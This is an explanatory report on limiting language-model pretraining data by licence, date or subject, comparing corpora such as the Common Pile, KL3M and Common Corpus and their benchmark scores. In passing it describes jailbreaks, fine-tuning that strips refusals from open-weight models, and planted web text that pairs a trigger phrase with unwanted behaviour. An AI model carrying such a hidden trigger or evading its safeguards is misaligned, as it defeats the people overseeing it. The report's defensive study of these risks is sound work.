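# Restricting pretraining data by provenance: licensed, public-domain, historical and filtered corpora as a safety measure

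## What it means to restrict a training corpus by provenance

Provenance restriction means choosing a language model's training text by where it came from. Developers of large language models usually gather as much of the public web as they can and then clean it up. Under a provenance restriction, they include a text only if its origin meets a rule, for example that its owner released it under a suitable licence, that it appeared before a chosen date, or that it came from a source the developer trusts. Content filtering is a related practice in which the developer removes text because of what it is about, whatever its origin. Both practices rest on the idea that keeping something out of a model may be easier than dealing with it once it is in.

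### How a model learns from text

Developers build a model in two main stages, and the first, pretraining, supplies most of its knowledge. The text used in this stage is the pretraining corpus. Software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. If p is the probability the model gave that token, training lowers the average of −log p over the text. The process runs through trillions of tokens. Grammar alone does not make p very high. To complete a sentence about the incubation period of measles, for example, a model has to predict the number of days, so the parameters come to encode facts as well as language. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025),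 in *The Common Pile v0.1*, treat pretraining as the source of both a model's command of language and its general knowledge.

A model fresh from pretraining continues whatever text it receives, so it may not answer a question. In post-training, the developer turns it into an assistant by training it further, on far less material, with examples of good answers and scores for its own attempts, until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests. Further training of an existing model is also called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the model's parameters can do it.

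Removing a document's influence from a trained model is hard. Each document shifts a great many parameters by tiny amounts, and each parameter is shaped by countless documents, so the model contains no separate entry for any one of them. Deleting the file from the corpus after training does not change the model. Retraining from scratch without the document removes its influence, but costs about as much as the original run. Post-training is far cheaper, but it mostly changes what a model will say and leaves much of its underlying knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI, a non-profit group that trains and publishes language models, argues that the usual safeguards suppress knowledge by training the model to refuse or by screening what users type. The many known "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a refusal) suggest that this suppression is fragile. Researchers have also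 developed unlearning methods, which alter a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain material.

The fragility matters more when a developer publishes a model's parameters. With a closed model, the developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and can monitor traffic, block prompts and close accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, run the model without those controls and train it further. That training can remove refusals, sometimes by accident. When EleutherAI fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia text with no hazardous material in it, the existing safeguards it was testing for comparison still broke down. A developer who intends to publish a model's parameters therefore has a particular reason to care about the training data.

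### Licence, date and subject

A licence rule admits a text if the law or the rights holder allows its reuse. Kandpal and colleagues used such a rule to build the Common Pile, a large corpus of licensed and public-domain text. They count a text as openly licensed if its rights holder has released it for anyone to use, change and share for any purpose. The Creative Commons licence CC BY, which requires only credit, meets that standard, but Creative Commons licences that forbid commercial use or altered versions do not. Public-domain works also qualify, whether their copyright has expired or, as with documents written by US federal employees, never existed.

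A date rule admits a text if it existed before some cutoff. A model trained on such a corpus is called a vintage model; one example is talkie, which was trained only on historical text. A subject rule, or content filtering, selects texts by what they contain, so strictly speaking it is not a provenance rule. It belongs here because it is also applied before training and because most of the safety evidence comes from it.

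The three rules can disagree about a single document, such as an open-access virology paper from 2015 that reports which mutations helped an animal virus to spread between mammals. Anyone may read an open-access paper for free, but it passes the licence rule only if the journal published it under a licence such as CC BY, and not under a non-commercial one. Kandpal and colleagues took openly licensed articles from PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's archive of biomedical papers, so their criteria admit papers like the CC BY version. A 2020 cutoff also admits the paper, while a 1930 cutoff excludes it along with all of molecular biology. A subject rule aimed at biological weapons would very likely exclude it under any licence and at any date, but would admit a paper from the same journal on attitudes to vaccination. Deciding which subjects to exclude takes judgement. To train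 its filter, EleutherAI drew on a public collection of about 20,000 papers labelled as relevant to biological risk and about 60,000 on biology in general.

The same paper can therefore be included under one rule and excluded under the other two. This doesn't make any of the rules defective, since a licence determines who may copy a text and a date shows when it was written, and neither has much bearing on what a reader could do with the contents. A developer can also apply several rules at once.

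### Which rule bears on which harm

People hope to prevent at least five different harms by choosing what goes into the corpus, and they can easily credit a selection rule with preventing a harm it barely affects.

Licence rules exist to prevent copyright infringement. If the rights holder gave permission, the copying that training involves is not infringement, provided the developer keeps to the terms. A model can still memorise licensed text and reproduce it word for word, as easily as any other text. The licence makes this reproduction more likely to be lawful but does not make it rarer. CC BY also requires credit, and Kandpal and colleagues note that tracing a model's output to the training texts that influenced it is still an open research problem. A date cutoff also helps if it is early enough, since books published before 1929 were in the US public domain when Kandpal and colleagues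 assembled their corpus. Neither a 2015 cutoff nor a filter for dangerous biology would prevent infringement.

The subject rule targets hazardous knowledge most directly. A model trained on nothing about making a weapon should be of little help in making one, even if it never refuses. A date rule also excludes hazards discovered after the cutoff, though chemists had published descriptions of explosives and war gases well before 1930. A licence rule doesn't target hazards, and it might even raise the proportion of hazardous material. Research funders often require open access, so scientific papers are plentiful among openly licensed texts, while most novels and newspapers from recent decades are missing. A legally clean corpus can therefore contain a lot of virology. As first collected, the Common Pile held 370 gigabytes of academic papers and 260 gigabytes of general web pages.

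It is harder to say which restriction would prevent bad conduct, which depends on a model's propensities (what it tends to do) rather than on what it knows. A model that trains on abuse may become abusive, and some researchers suspect that stories about deceitful machines teach models to deceive. Filtering by subject could remove such text, but bad conduct lacks the distinctive vocabulary of a topic like virology, and a model may need some acquaintance with abuse to recognise it. EleutherAI observes that filtering seems to work for biological risk but not for toxic language. An early cutoff date removes nearly everything written about AI systems, though Karel Čapek's play about a robot revolt dates from 1920. It also fills the corpus with the racial and sexual attitudes of its period. Restricting by licence raises the share of government documents and computer code and lowers the share of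 gossip. Any effect on conduct would be a side effect of that change in mixture, and one would have to measure it to know its direction.

Planted text is material that someone publishes in the hope that developers will collect it, such as pages that pair an odd phrase with some unwanted behaviour so that the phrase later triggers the behaviour. Requiring an open licence does not prevent this, because attackers can attach one to their own pages. Developers can make planting harder by admitting only sources they have reason to trust. Kandpal and colleagues chose more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand as sources of speech transcripts, rather than searching automatically for a licence label, which anyone can use. They did this to avoid licence laundering, the redistribution of a copyrighted work under a licence that does not apply, but the same care would also make planting harder. Their corpus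 also contains wikis, which outsiders can edit. A rule that admits only text published before a date such as 1920 gives stronger protection in principle, because an attacker cannot add to what was published then, but it depends on the documents being dated correctly. Subject filters catch planted text only if it concerns the filtered subject.

If a test's questions and answers are in the training corpus, the test is contaminated, and a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Limiting the corpus to documents from before the test was written rules this out, if the documents are dated correctly. A licence rule does not, since many test sets are openly licensed, but it helps indirectly. A developer with permission to redistribute the corpus can publish it, and outsiders can then search it for the test. *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's announcement of its corpus of that name, lists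 checking for such leakage as one reason to release training data.

### Why developers turned to licensed text

None of the projects' main motives concerned dangerous models. Kandpal and colleagues cite the lawsuits and the billions of dollars it would cost to pay the people who wrote pretraining text, even at low wages. They also raise the issue of consent, noting that the number of websites blocking AI companies' crawlers rose sharply in mid-2023. They add that researchers need to share training data to study how it shapes a model, and that an earlier EleutherAI corpus, the Pile, had drawn takedown demands under US copyright law. EleutherAI argues that the lawsuits have hardly changed where companies get their text but have made them much more secretive about it. Researchers at some companies told the group that they could not publish their work on data because of litigation.

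These are good reasons, but they do not amount to a safety case. The announcement's only argument close to safety is for disclosure. If companies warn that their products could help people design weapons, auditors should be able to check whether the companies filtered out such material. A licence makes that openness easier, but whether a licensed corpus yields a safer model is a separate claim. When EleutherAI set out to test a safety effect in *Deep Ignorance*, it filtered a standard web corpus by subject instead of using the Common Pile.

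The legal risk that licensed corpora avoid is unsettled, particularly in the United States, where most of the suits depend on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission, especially for a new purpose. In June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's use of books to train its Claude models was "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair. Another California judge ruled for Meta in a similar case that month, but wrote that training generative models on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. Alsup also found that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites, and the company settled that part of the case for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each and received final court approval in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Judge approves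 a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against the developer, Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' summaries of points of law to build a competing search engine, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The court stressed that Ross's product was not generative AI, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested almost immediately in pending cases. The most prominent of these are the combined suits by authors, the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked in September for a decision without trial, and on 6 November the judge accepted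 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026). Kang's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) counts 29 briefs for the plaintiffs, 19 for the defendants (including one from Kang's own organisation) and 8 for neither. At least 44 of the briefs discuss "market dilution", the theory that AI-generated works harm authors by crowding out their work.

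A developer with permission for every text does not have to wait for the outcome. The judge in the Anthropic case accepted the training but objected to where the copies came from, which shows that provenance can also matter in a narrower sense than licensing.

Restricting a corpus for safety raises the question of how much useful capability the model loses. Every rule shrinks the corpus unevenly, so the model may become weaker in general or lack only particular knowledge, some of which its users need. For example, a filter that removes pandemic research to keep it from terrorists also keeps it from medical students. A second question is whether leaving a text out protects more reliably than removing its effects after training. It seems that it should, because users can't extract knowledge the model never acquired. However, the model may learn the same material from a text that nobody thought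 to exclude, a user may supply it in the prompt, and anyone with the missing papers can train an open-weight model on them. Only experiments can show how much protection remains in these cases.

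## How a corpus of licensed and public-domain text is assembled

Builders of licensed corpora treat every text as off limits until they find evidence of permission, and much of their work is deciding what counts as evidence. They can't start from the web and delete whatever is under copyright, because nobody has a list of copyrighted works to check it against. The US Copyright Office keeps no such list in a form that software can read, and ownership information on the open internet is often missing or impossible to verify. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made both points in a June 2026 Techdirt post opposing a Californian bill that would make developers disclose the copyrighted works they train on.

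### Thirty sources

Kandpal and colleagues used the Open Definition, a standard published by the Open Knowledge Foundation, to decide which licences to accept for the Common Pile. The standard covers public-domain works, CC BY, the common free-software licences and CC BY-SA, the "share-alike" licence that Wikipedia uses. Anyone who adapts a CC BY-SA work must release the result on the same terms.

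The team then looked for large collections of such text and settled on 30 sources. Together they hold 7.6 terabytes, which the project rounds up to eight. Computer code makes up 4,775 gigabytes, or 63 per cent, because the free-software movement has spent decades persuading programmers to license their work openly. Government and legal documents come next with 1,172 gigabytes, most of it US patents. Wikis supply 528 gigabytes, public-domain books 244, online forums 165, educational materials 15 and openly licensed news sites 0.4. The corpus also includes academic papers and web pages.

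The team checked licences differently depending on the source. For biomedical papers, it relied on the licence the journal had recorded. For open-access books, it also searched the opening and closing pages for a known form of licence statement and dropped any book that lacked one. If a code repository contained files under several licences, every licence had to qualify.

### When the label is wrong

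These checks assume that the label on a text is true, but often it isn't. The best-known problem is licence laundering, in which someone redistributes a work under a licence they had no right to grant, and every later copy carries the same false label. Software can't detect this from the text alone, so Kandpal and colleagues judged sources instead of individual documents. They admitted a source only if they were confident that the rights holders had supplied the licences. That ruled out OpenAlex, a very large catalogue of scholarly work whose licence data is known to contain errors, and YouTube Commons, a ready-made set of transcripts. Some laundered text still got through. The team later removed some of the roughly 330,000 wikis archived by volunteers because they looked like collections of song lyrics or transcripts.

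A dataset's licence can also be genuine but not cover the documents in it, because whoever compiled the dataset may have rights in the compilation without owning any of the documents. Several well-known web corpora, including Dolma and FineWeb, carry an open database licence called ODC-By, whose terms exclude the individual pages. A developer who read only the dataset's label would wrongly conclude that a large part of the web was free to use. The Common Pile draws on a dataset of this kind, a collection of scientific papers called peS2o, but the team checked each paper's licence and kept only the 6.3 million papers that qualified.

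Many datasets of text generated by language models carry an open licence, but the law hasn't settled whether that licence is valid if the model was trained on unlicensed books. As a precaution, Kandpal and colleagues left out model-generated text.

The team has no comparable way to handle quotations. A report by a US federal agency is in the public domain, but a passage it quotes from a recent book may still belong to the book's publisher, and finding every such passage in millions of documents is impractical. The team acknowledges that, despite careful checking, the corpus probably contains some of this material, along with laundered text it failed to spot and works whose owners have changed the licence since late 2024, when the team collected most of the text.

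### Finding licensed pages on the open web

The web portion of the Common Pile shows why so much of the work is manual. The team started with 52 snapshots from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has been copying large parts of the web for more than a decade. They first used a regular expression, a text-matching pattern, to find pages that mention CC BY, CC BY-SA or CC0 (a declaration that gives up all rights).

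A text search for licence notices matches many pages that aren't openly licensed. A newspaper article with a CC BY photograph, for example, has to credit the photographer and name the licence, so the page matches even though the article itself is under full copyright. The search also misses openly licensed pages, since many sites show their licence as an image badge, which a text search can't detect. Other sites state their terms unclearly, such as "Licensed under MIT-ish terms", or "All rights reserved" next to a CC BY notice.

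Reviewers took the 1,000 apparently openly licensed web domains that contributed the most text and checked whether the licence applied to everything written there. Only 537 passed, so a project that relied on the licence label alone would have taken in a great deal of copyrighted writing. Later cleaning cut the text from the remaining domains from 260 gigabytes to 58.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a multilingual corpus from the French company PleIAs, reviews three earlier attempts to find Creative Commons pages in web archives and reports that they all had the same trouble identifying licences. The corpus leaves out such pages for the time being.

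### From raw text to training mixture

Licensed and public-domain text makes poor training material until it is cleaned. The Common Pile removed text in languages other than English and used a classifier to discard the noisiest web pages. Scanned books contain errors from optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns page images into text, so the Common Pile also dropped documents whose words were too improbable to be real English. It replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. Two further classifiers, trained on a public collection of abusive online comments, removed toxic passages from some sources. These sources included a collection of pre-1929 books but not Project Gutenberg, another library of old books.

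The team then removed duplicates across all the sources at once, counting two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 per cent of their 20-word sequences. For code, the team kept 15 programming languages and used classifiers to select files that were well documented and instructive. Filtering and deduplication together reduced the corpus from 7,558 gigabytes to 1,838. Code fell from 4,775 gigabytes to 260, and the volunteer-archived wikis from 438 to 14.

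The last step was to decide how heavily to weight each source in training. The team trained a small model on each of the larger sources separately and compared the results on standard tests. Size was a poor guide to quality, so the team set the weights by judgement, repeating the best sources up to six times in a run of one trillion tokens and using only a quarter of the text from the weakest. Patents made up 36 per cent of the filtered text but only 4 per cent of the training mix.

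This weighting matters for safety because it changes the subject matter far more than the licence rule does. Academic papers were about 5 per cent of the raw corpus but account for about 34 per cent of the tokens in the final mixture. The largest source of papers, peS2o, leans towards the life sciences. Of its roughly 6.3 million papers, 2.4 million are labelled "medicine" and 1.5 million "biology", with some carrying both labels. No filter in the pipeline screens for hazardous knowledge, so a paper on how a pathogen spreads would pass them all, and it would probably be repeated six times in training.

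### Stricter and looser rules

In *The KL3M Data Project*, Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz (2025) consider the Open Definition too generous. Their corpus, KL3M, began as training data for legal language models, and they put each source through three tests in order. They first ask whether the text was free of copyright from the start, as US federal documents and court decisions are. If not, they ask whether it has since entered the public domain, which is why they use the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* and not a recent one. If the text is still under copyright, they ask whether its licence leaves users practically unencumbered.

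Few licences pass the third test. Share-alike licences always fail because, on the paper's reading, they would require any model trained on the text to be released on the same terms, which excludes Wikipedia. CC BY passes only where giving credit is feasible, for instance where a single body such as the European Union owns the whole collection. The rules also cover contracts, since a website's terms of use may forbid scraping or machine learning even where copyright law would allow it. Applying the rules still takes judgement. The paper describes the UK's Open Government Licence as restricting computational analysis in ways that would complicate training, but includes UK legislation released under that licence.

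KL3M still holds 132 million documents from 16 sources, or roughly 1.35 trillion tokens by its builders' estimate. Nearly all of it comes from government bodies, but about 72 per cent of the tokens are documents that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), so the typical passage is closer to an annual report than to a statute. The corpus also covers a wide range of other subjects, including a 1951 handbook for loggers and food-safety advice on cooking turducken.

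Applying KL3M's rules to the Common Pile would probably remove about half of the training mixture, including most of the text in which people explain things to one another. The ban on share-alike licences would remove Wikipedia, its sister sites and the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange, which together make up 22 per cent of the mixture. The limit on CC BY would probably remove most of peS2o, another 27 per cent, because no developer could give credit for six million papers in a model's answers.

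Common Corpus contains about two trillion tokens, slightly less than half of them English, in six collections. The largest, with 886 billion tokens, consists of old books and newspapers from libraries in Europe and the United States. About 57 per cent of the corpus is in the public domain, so dates mattered as much as licences. For authors outside the US, Langlais and colleagues required 70 years since the author's death, and they matched names against Wikidata, a public database, to find dates of death. For US authors, they required 95 years since publication. When an author couldn't be identified, as with most newspapers, they used a cutoff of 1884, which allows for the author living another 70 years, followed by 70 years of copyright.

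Researchers on rival projects question how well the modern material in Common Corpus was checked. Kandpal and colleagues object that it doesn't keep full licence information for every document and that it relies on OpenAlex, which supplies 192 billion tokens, or about a tenth of the total. Common Corpus also includes YouTube Commons, with transcripts of two million videos selected by their CC BY label, whereas the Common Pile used 1.1 million videos from channels that people had vetted. Bommarito and colleagues say that even a cursory look at Common Corpus turns up a significant quantity of copyrighted or restrictively licensed text, but they give no figure. The projects also differ over machine-written text. Langlais and colleagues repaired scanning errors with a model built on Meta's Llama 3, which can end up rewriting the passage when a page is badly damaged. The Common Pile's rule on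 machine-written text would arguably exclude such pages.

Some later projects avoid relying on another corpus's labels. Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, gathered 155 billion tokens of German from 41 sources, using only established providers whose licensing they could verify. Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, compiled a corpus with 36 billion tokens of Dutch that no other pretraining corpus contains. They also included text from Common Corpus after screening it again for compliance.

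The clearest evidence of how a licence rule's strictness affects a corpus's contents comes from an older and smaller project. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) built the Open License Corpus in three tiers. The first admits only public-domain text, the second adds material under permissive software licences, and the third adds material under licences that require credit. The table gives each subject's share of the tokens, and includes the Pile, which had no licence rule, for comparison.

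| | Public domain only | Plus software licences | Plus attribution licences | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens (billions) | 31 | 100 | 228 | 332 |
| Legal | 86% | 27% | 12% | 9% |
| Code | 0% | 59% | 26% | 10% |
| Science | 4% | 1% | 31% | 26% |
| Wikipedia | 0% | 0% | 16% | 4% |
| Conversation | 0% | 6% | 12% | 10% |
| Books | 9% | 3% | 1% | 14% |
| Unverified web pages | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

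Under the strictest rule, the corpus is almost entirely legal text. The first relaxation makes it mostly code, and the second adds science and encyclopedias. No tier includes many books or any general web pages, and news makes up less than 1 per cent of every tier. Stricter rules seem to reduce variety more reliably than size. KL3M follows tighter rules than the third tier but has about six times as many tokens, because governments and stock-market regulators publish enormous amounts of a few kinds of text.

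Licence labels can also be misleading. The Open License Corpus includes conversations from Hacker News, a technology forum. Min and colleagues recorded these as under the permissive MIT licence, but Kandpal and colleagues say that Hacker News has no open licence.

### Buying permission, and honouring refusals

A developer can also pay for text. The Copyright Alliance, a rights holders' group, lists licensing agreements in *AI Licensing* (2025), which it was still updating in October 2026, and presents them as evidence of "robust and expanding licensing markets". Paying gives developers access to material that open licences miss, such as recent journalism. But publishers that sell access to their archives usually don't let buyers redistribute the text, so paid licensing brings back the secrecy that open corpora were meant to end.

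*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, a model whose developers bought a licence to text from Genios, a German press and business database. They publish every source and its weight in the mixture, but release only aggregate statistics for the Genios text. That text makes up 1.3 per cent of the tokens in the first phase of training and is the only component that keeps the model from meeting the stricter standard for open data. Most of the remaining data is what the paper calls "openly available", a much weaker condition than openly licensed. It includes large web corpora that anyone can download but whose pages mostly belong to other people, so the Genios licence does little to establish permission for the rest.

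The third approach is to use whatever the owner hasn't refused. EU law allows text and data mining of published works, including by companies, unless the rights holder reserves the right. Apertus, an open model from Switzerland, is the most prominent attempt to train within such limits. According to *Apertus* (2025), its developers removed all data from websites whose owners had refused access to the main AI crawlers by January 2025, and used only permissively licensed code. The rule covers everything from a site, so a refusal in 2024 also removes pages crawled years earlier. Nobody granted permission for most of the remaining content, although the paper describes it as permissive. The model could not have covered its 1,811 languages under a licence rule, because openly licensed text is scarce in nearly all of them.

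How much an opt-out rule removes depends on which refusals the developer counts. A site can refuse in robots.txt, a file that crawlers read automatically, or in its terms of service, which are written for people, and the two often differ. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that sites had fully blocked crawlers from about 5 per cent of C4, a widely used web corpus, while terms of service restricted 45 per cent. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief paid for by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out system as a reasonable balance but argues that it can work only if opt-outs are standardised and machine-readable.

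An opt-out also comes too late for a model that has already learned from the text. To address this, Min and colleagues trained a model's parameters only on low-risk text and put copyrighted material in a separate store, which the model retrieves from when producing an answer. If an owner objects, the developer can delete the text from the store without retraining the model.

### Whether an open licence is consent

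Critics of the licensed-text projects argue that permission to copy is not consent to AI training. Someone who released a tutorial under CC BY in 2012 wanted other people to read and adapt it, and could hardly have foreseen a commercial product trained on it that competes with its author. Roughly half of the Common Pile dates from before 2020, when few people outside the field had heard of language models.

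Kandpal and colleagues concede that choosing an open licence doesn't show that the author had language models in mind. But they argue that open licences are deliberately broad, and that most extend the rights to "all media and formats whether now known or hereafter devised". An author who chooses such a licence has agreed to uses they can't foresee. The team calls its corpus a substantial first step towards ethical data and doesn't claim to have settled the matter.

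This is a strong legal argument, and it also has moral force for people who chose their licence knowingly. The moral argument is weaker for people who didn't really choose. The Common Pile includes comments from GitHub, the code-hosting site, whose terms of service give every comment the licence of the project it appears under. A person who reported a bug there has licensed the report, probably without noticing. Stack Exchange raises a different difficulty, because its content's licence allows copying whether or not the company wants it. The company stopped posting its full archive for public download in July 2024, and the Common Pile used a copy that volunteers had uploaded that December.

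Consent to use text also comes with conditions. Bommarito and colleagues asked the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, how a developer could lawfully train on its text. The foundation replied that many AI companies may not be complying with the letter or the spirit of the licences, and that a general notice to customers would not be enough, because the notice has to reach everyone with whom the content is shared. If the foundation is right, most developers who train on Wikipedia are breaking the terms under which its contributors shared their work, since nobody can yet reliably trace an answer to the articles behind it. Bommarito and colleagues acknowledge that this is only one interpretation, and a court might decide that the condition doesn't apply to training.

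KL3M avoids that dispute by leaving Wikipedia out, and its builders describe the project as resting on "positive legal rights and consent". The legal rights are well documented, but evidence of consent is harder to find. Companies file reports with the SEC because the law requires it, and the people named in court records had even less choice about being included.

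## What restricting the licence costs in capability

A licence rule leaves a developer with less text and less variety. In experiments that train identical models on different corpora, the narrower range lowers small models' scores on standard tests by several points, mostly in everyday knowledge. The shortage of text should matter more as models grow, but there is much less evidence on this, because the largest licensed-text models with published scores are small by current standards.

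### Identical models, different text

In the cleanest comparison, Kandpal and colleagues trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each of seven corpora. The settings were the same each time, so differences in score come mostly from the text. Four of the corpora are restricted by licence: KL3M, the Open License Corpus, Common Corpus and the Comma mixture, a filtered and reweighted form of the Common Pile. The other three are the Pile, OSCAR (a lightly filtered web corpus) and FineWeb (a web corpus cleaned by the best methods of its time).

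All seven tests are multiple-choice, and the table shows the percentage of correct answers. ARC consists of school science questions, and MMLU consists of exam questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects. In HellaSwag, the model picks the sentence that most plausibly continues a description of an everyday activity. PIQA tests knowledge of how to do practical things with ordinary objects. OpenBookQA covers elementary science, CommonSenseQA covers general common sense, and SocialIQA covers how people react to one another.

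| Training text | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | OpenBookQA | CommonSenseQA | SocialIQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 28.4 | 26.8 | 38.0 | 34.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.4 | 27.7 | 38.5 | 35.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 37.7 | 35.7 |
| Comma mixture | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 32.4 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
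| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 28.6 | 31.5 | 38.2 | 38.0 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 30.4 | 32.1 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 34.2 | 33.6 | 40.3 | 42.4 |
| Random guessing | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 20 | 33 | 29 |

The last column is the plain mean of the seven scores. The paper's averages are one to two points higher for every corpus, as if they included an eighth test with scores near 50 per cent, but the ranking is the same.

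On this evidence, the licence rule lowers scores by about three points relative to FineWeb and not at all relative to the Pile. The Comma mixture beats the next-best licensed corpus by 3.5 points, so at this scale careful selection and weighting matter about as much as access to the unlicensed web. The model trained on KL3M came last and did little better than chance on MMLU. But KL3M was built for legal work, and apart from a few MMLU subjects these tests contain no law. The low scores show how narrow the corpus is, but they are weak evidence of how well a KL3M model would draft a contract.

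Kandpal and colleagues point out that the Comma model did best on the two tests closest to scholarship, MMLU and ARC. The lead is very small. On ARC it ties with FineWeb, and on MMLU it is 0.4 points ahead in a range where every model is within five points of guessing. The losses are much larger: 8.3 points behind FineWeb on HellaSwag, 7.6 on PIQA and 4.0 on CommonSenseQA. (The paper's text also places the Comma model behind the Pile on HellaSwag, but its own results table has it 4.1 points ahead.)

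The likely reason is that some kinds of writing carry open licences more often than others. Academic papers make up about a third of the Comma mixture, which helps with science questions. Kandpal and colleagues cite other research finding that HellaSwag scores depend heavily on personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sport, and people who write such pages rarely attach a licence to them. The team offers this only as a possible explanation and didn't test it by adding blogs. In a side experiment, leaving out a set of openly licensed question-and-answer datasets, about half a per cent of the mixture, lowered the HellaSwag score from 39.9 to 37.6, which suggests that small amounts of the right text matter.

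For a developer interested in safety, losing knowledge of cooking and football while keeping the science is the wrong way round.

### A longer test

Twenty-eight billion tokens is a very short training run. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of the same size on 300 billion tokens per corpus and averaged their scores on eleven tests. Models trained on the Comma mixture averaged 50 per cent and those trained on the English part of Common Corpus 47, compared with 57 for FineWeb-Edu, a selection of FineWeb's more educational pages. Two other web corpora, DCLM and Nemotron-CC-HQ, produced higher scores than FineWeb-Edu, so the Comma mixture trails the best unlicensed text by more than seven points.

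The tie on ARC disappears in this test. On the harder half of ARC, the Comma model scored 36 per cent and the FineWeb-Edu model 48, and on the easier half they scored 63 and 77. Evidently a model can learn school science better from an unlicensed corpus selected for educational value than from a licensed one full of research papers. Common Corpus was the weakest corpus at every model size Nezhurina and colleagues tried, even though they used only its English text. Its poor results here therefore can't be explained by the fact that less than half of the full corpus is English.

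Repetition probably doesn't explain these losses. The Common Pile team planned to use its best sources six times in a trillion tokens, so a run of 300 billion tokens would use them about twice, which does almost no harm. The model's training data lacked variety. Nezhurina and colleagues also found that the gaps between most corpora widen as models grow. This suggests that the licence rule lowers a larger model's score by more than seven points, but nobody has run the same comparison above 1.7 billion parameters.

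Licensed text has an advantage in programming, which neither set of averages includes. *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained by the same procedure on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The Comma model solved 22 per cent of them, while models trained on DCLM and Nemotron-CC-HQ solved 1 per cent or fewer. Licensed corpora contain much more code than web corpora of this kind.

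### What "competitive" means for the Comma models

Kandpal and colleagues also trained two larger models, each with seven billion parameters. Comma v0.1-1T was trained on one trillion tokens, and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion, in two passes through the same mixture. The team describes them as competitive with models of the same size trained on about as many tokens of unlicensed text. The table gives results for six of the eleven tests. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, scored by whether at least one of ten attempts works.

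| Model | Tokens (trillions) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | PIQA | HumanEval | MBPP | Mean of 11 tests | Mean without programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma v0.1-1T | 1 | 42.4 | 52.8 | 62.6 | 70.8 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 | 34.8 | 44.5 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 19.9 | 27.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| MPT | 1 | 30.2 | 46.5 | 77.6 | 77.3 | 27.3 | 33.2 | 54.3 | 59.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 | 40.3 | 44.5 | 72.6 | 78.0 | 27.6 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 59.8 |
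| StableLM | 1 | 45.2 | 50.8 | 75.6 | 77.0 | 23.1 | 32.0 | 54.0 | 59.9 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 1 | 27.8 | 42.8 | 70.3 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 15.9 | 48.6 | 56.4 |
| Comma v0.1-2T | 2 | 49.8 | 45.8 | 64.4 | 72.5 | 44.2 | 41.5 | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 76.2 | 76.7 | 26.1 | 28.5 | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeekLLM | 2 | 48.5 | 49.5 | 74.1 | 77.8 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| OLMo Twin | 2 | 28.2 | 45.2 | 73.4 | 77.9 | 18.2 | 27.5 | 51.6 | 58.0 |
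| Qwen3 8B | 36 | 77.0 | 57.2 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 94.5 | 67.5 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Averaged over all the tests, Comma v0.1-1T narrowly beats all five rivals at its budget, and Comma v0.1-2T comes second of four. Much of this depends on the two programming tests. Without them, Comma v0.1-1T drops to fifth of six, though only a point behind the leader, and Comma v0.1-2T falls 1.5 points behind Llama 2. Both Comma models are still weaker on everyday knowledge, trailing every rival by at least seven points on HellaSwag and at least four on PIQA.

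Individual scores in this table are noisy. Comma v0.1-2T scored seven points lower on ARC-Challenge than the model trained on half as much text, though it is very unlikely to have learned less science. When the team repeated the one-trillion-token run with larger batches of text per training step, the ARC-Challenge score changed by almost four points but the overall average changed by only 0.2. The averages are therefore more reliable than any single column.

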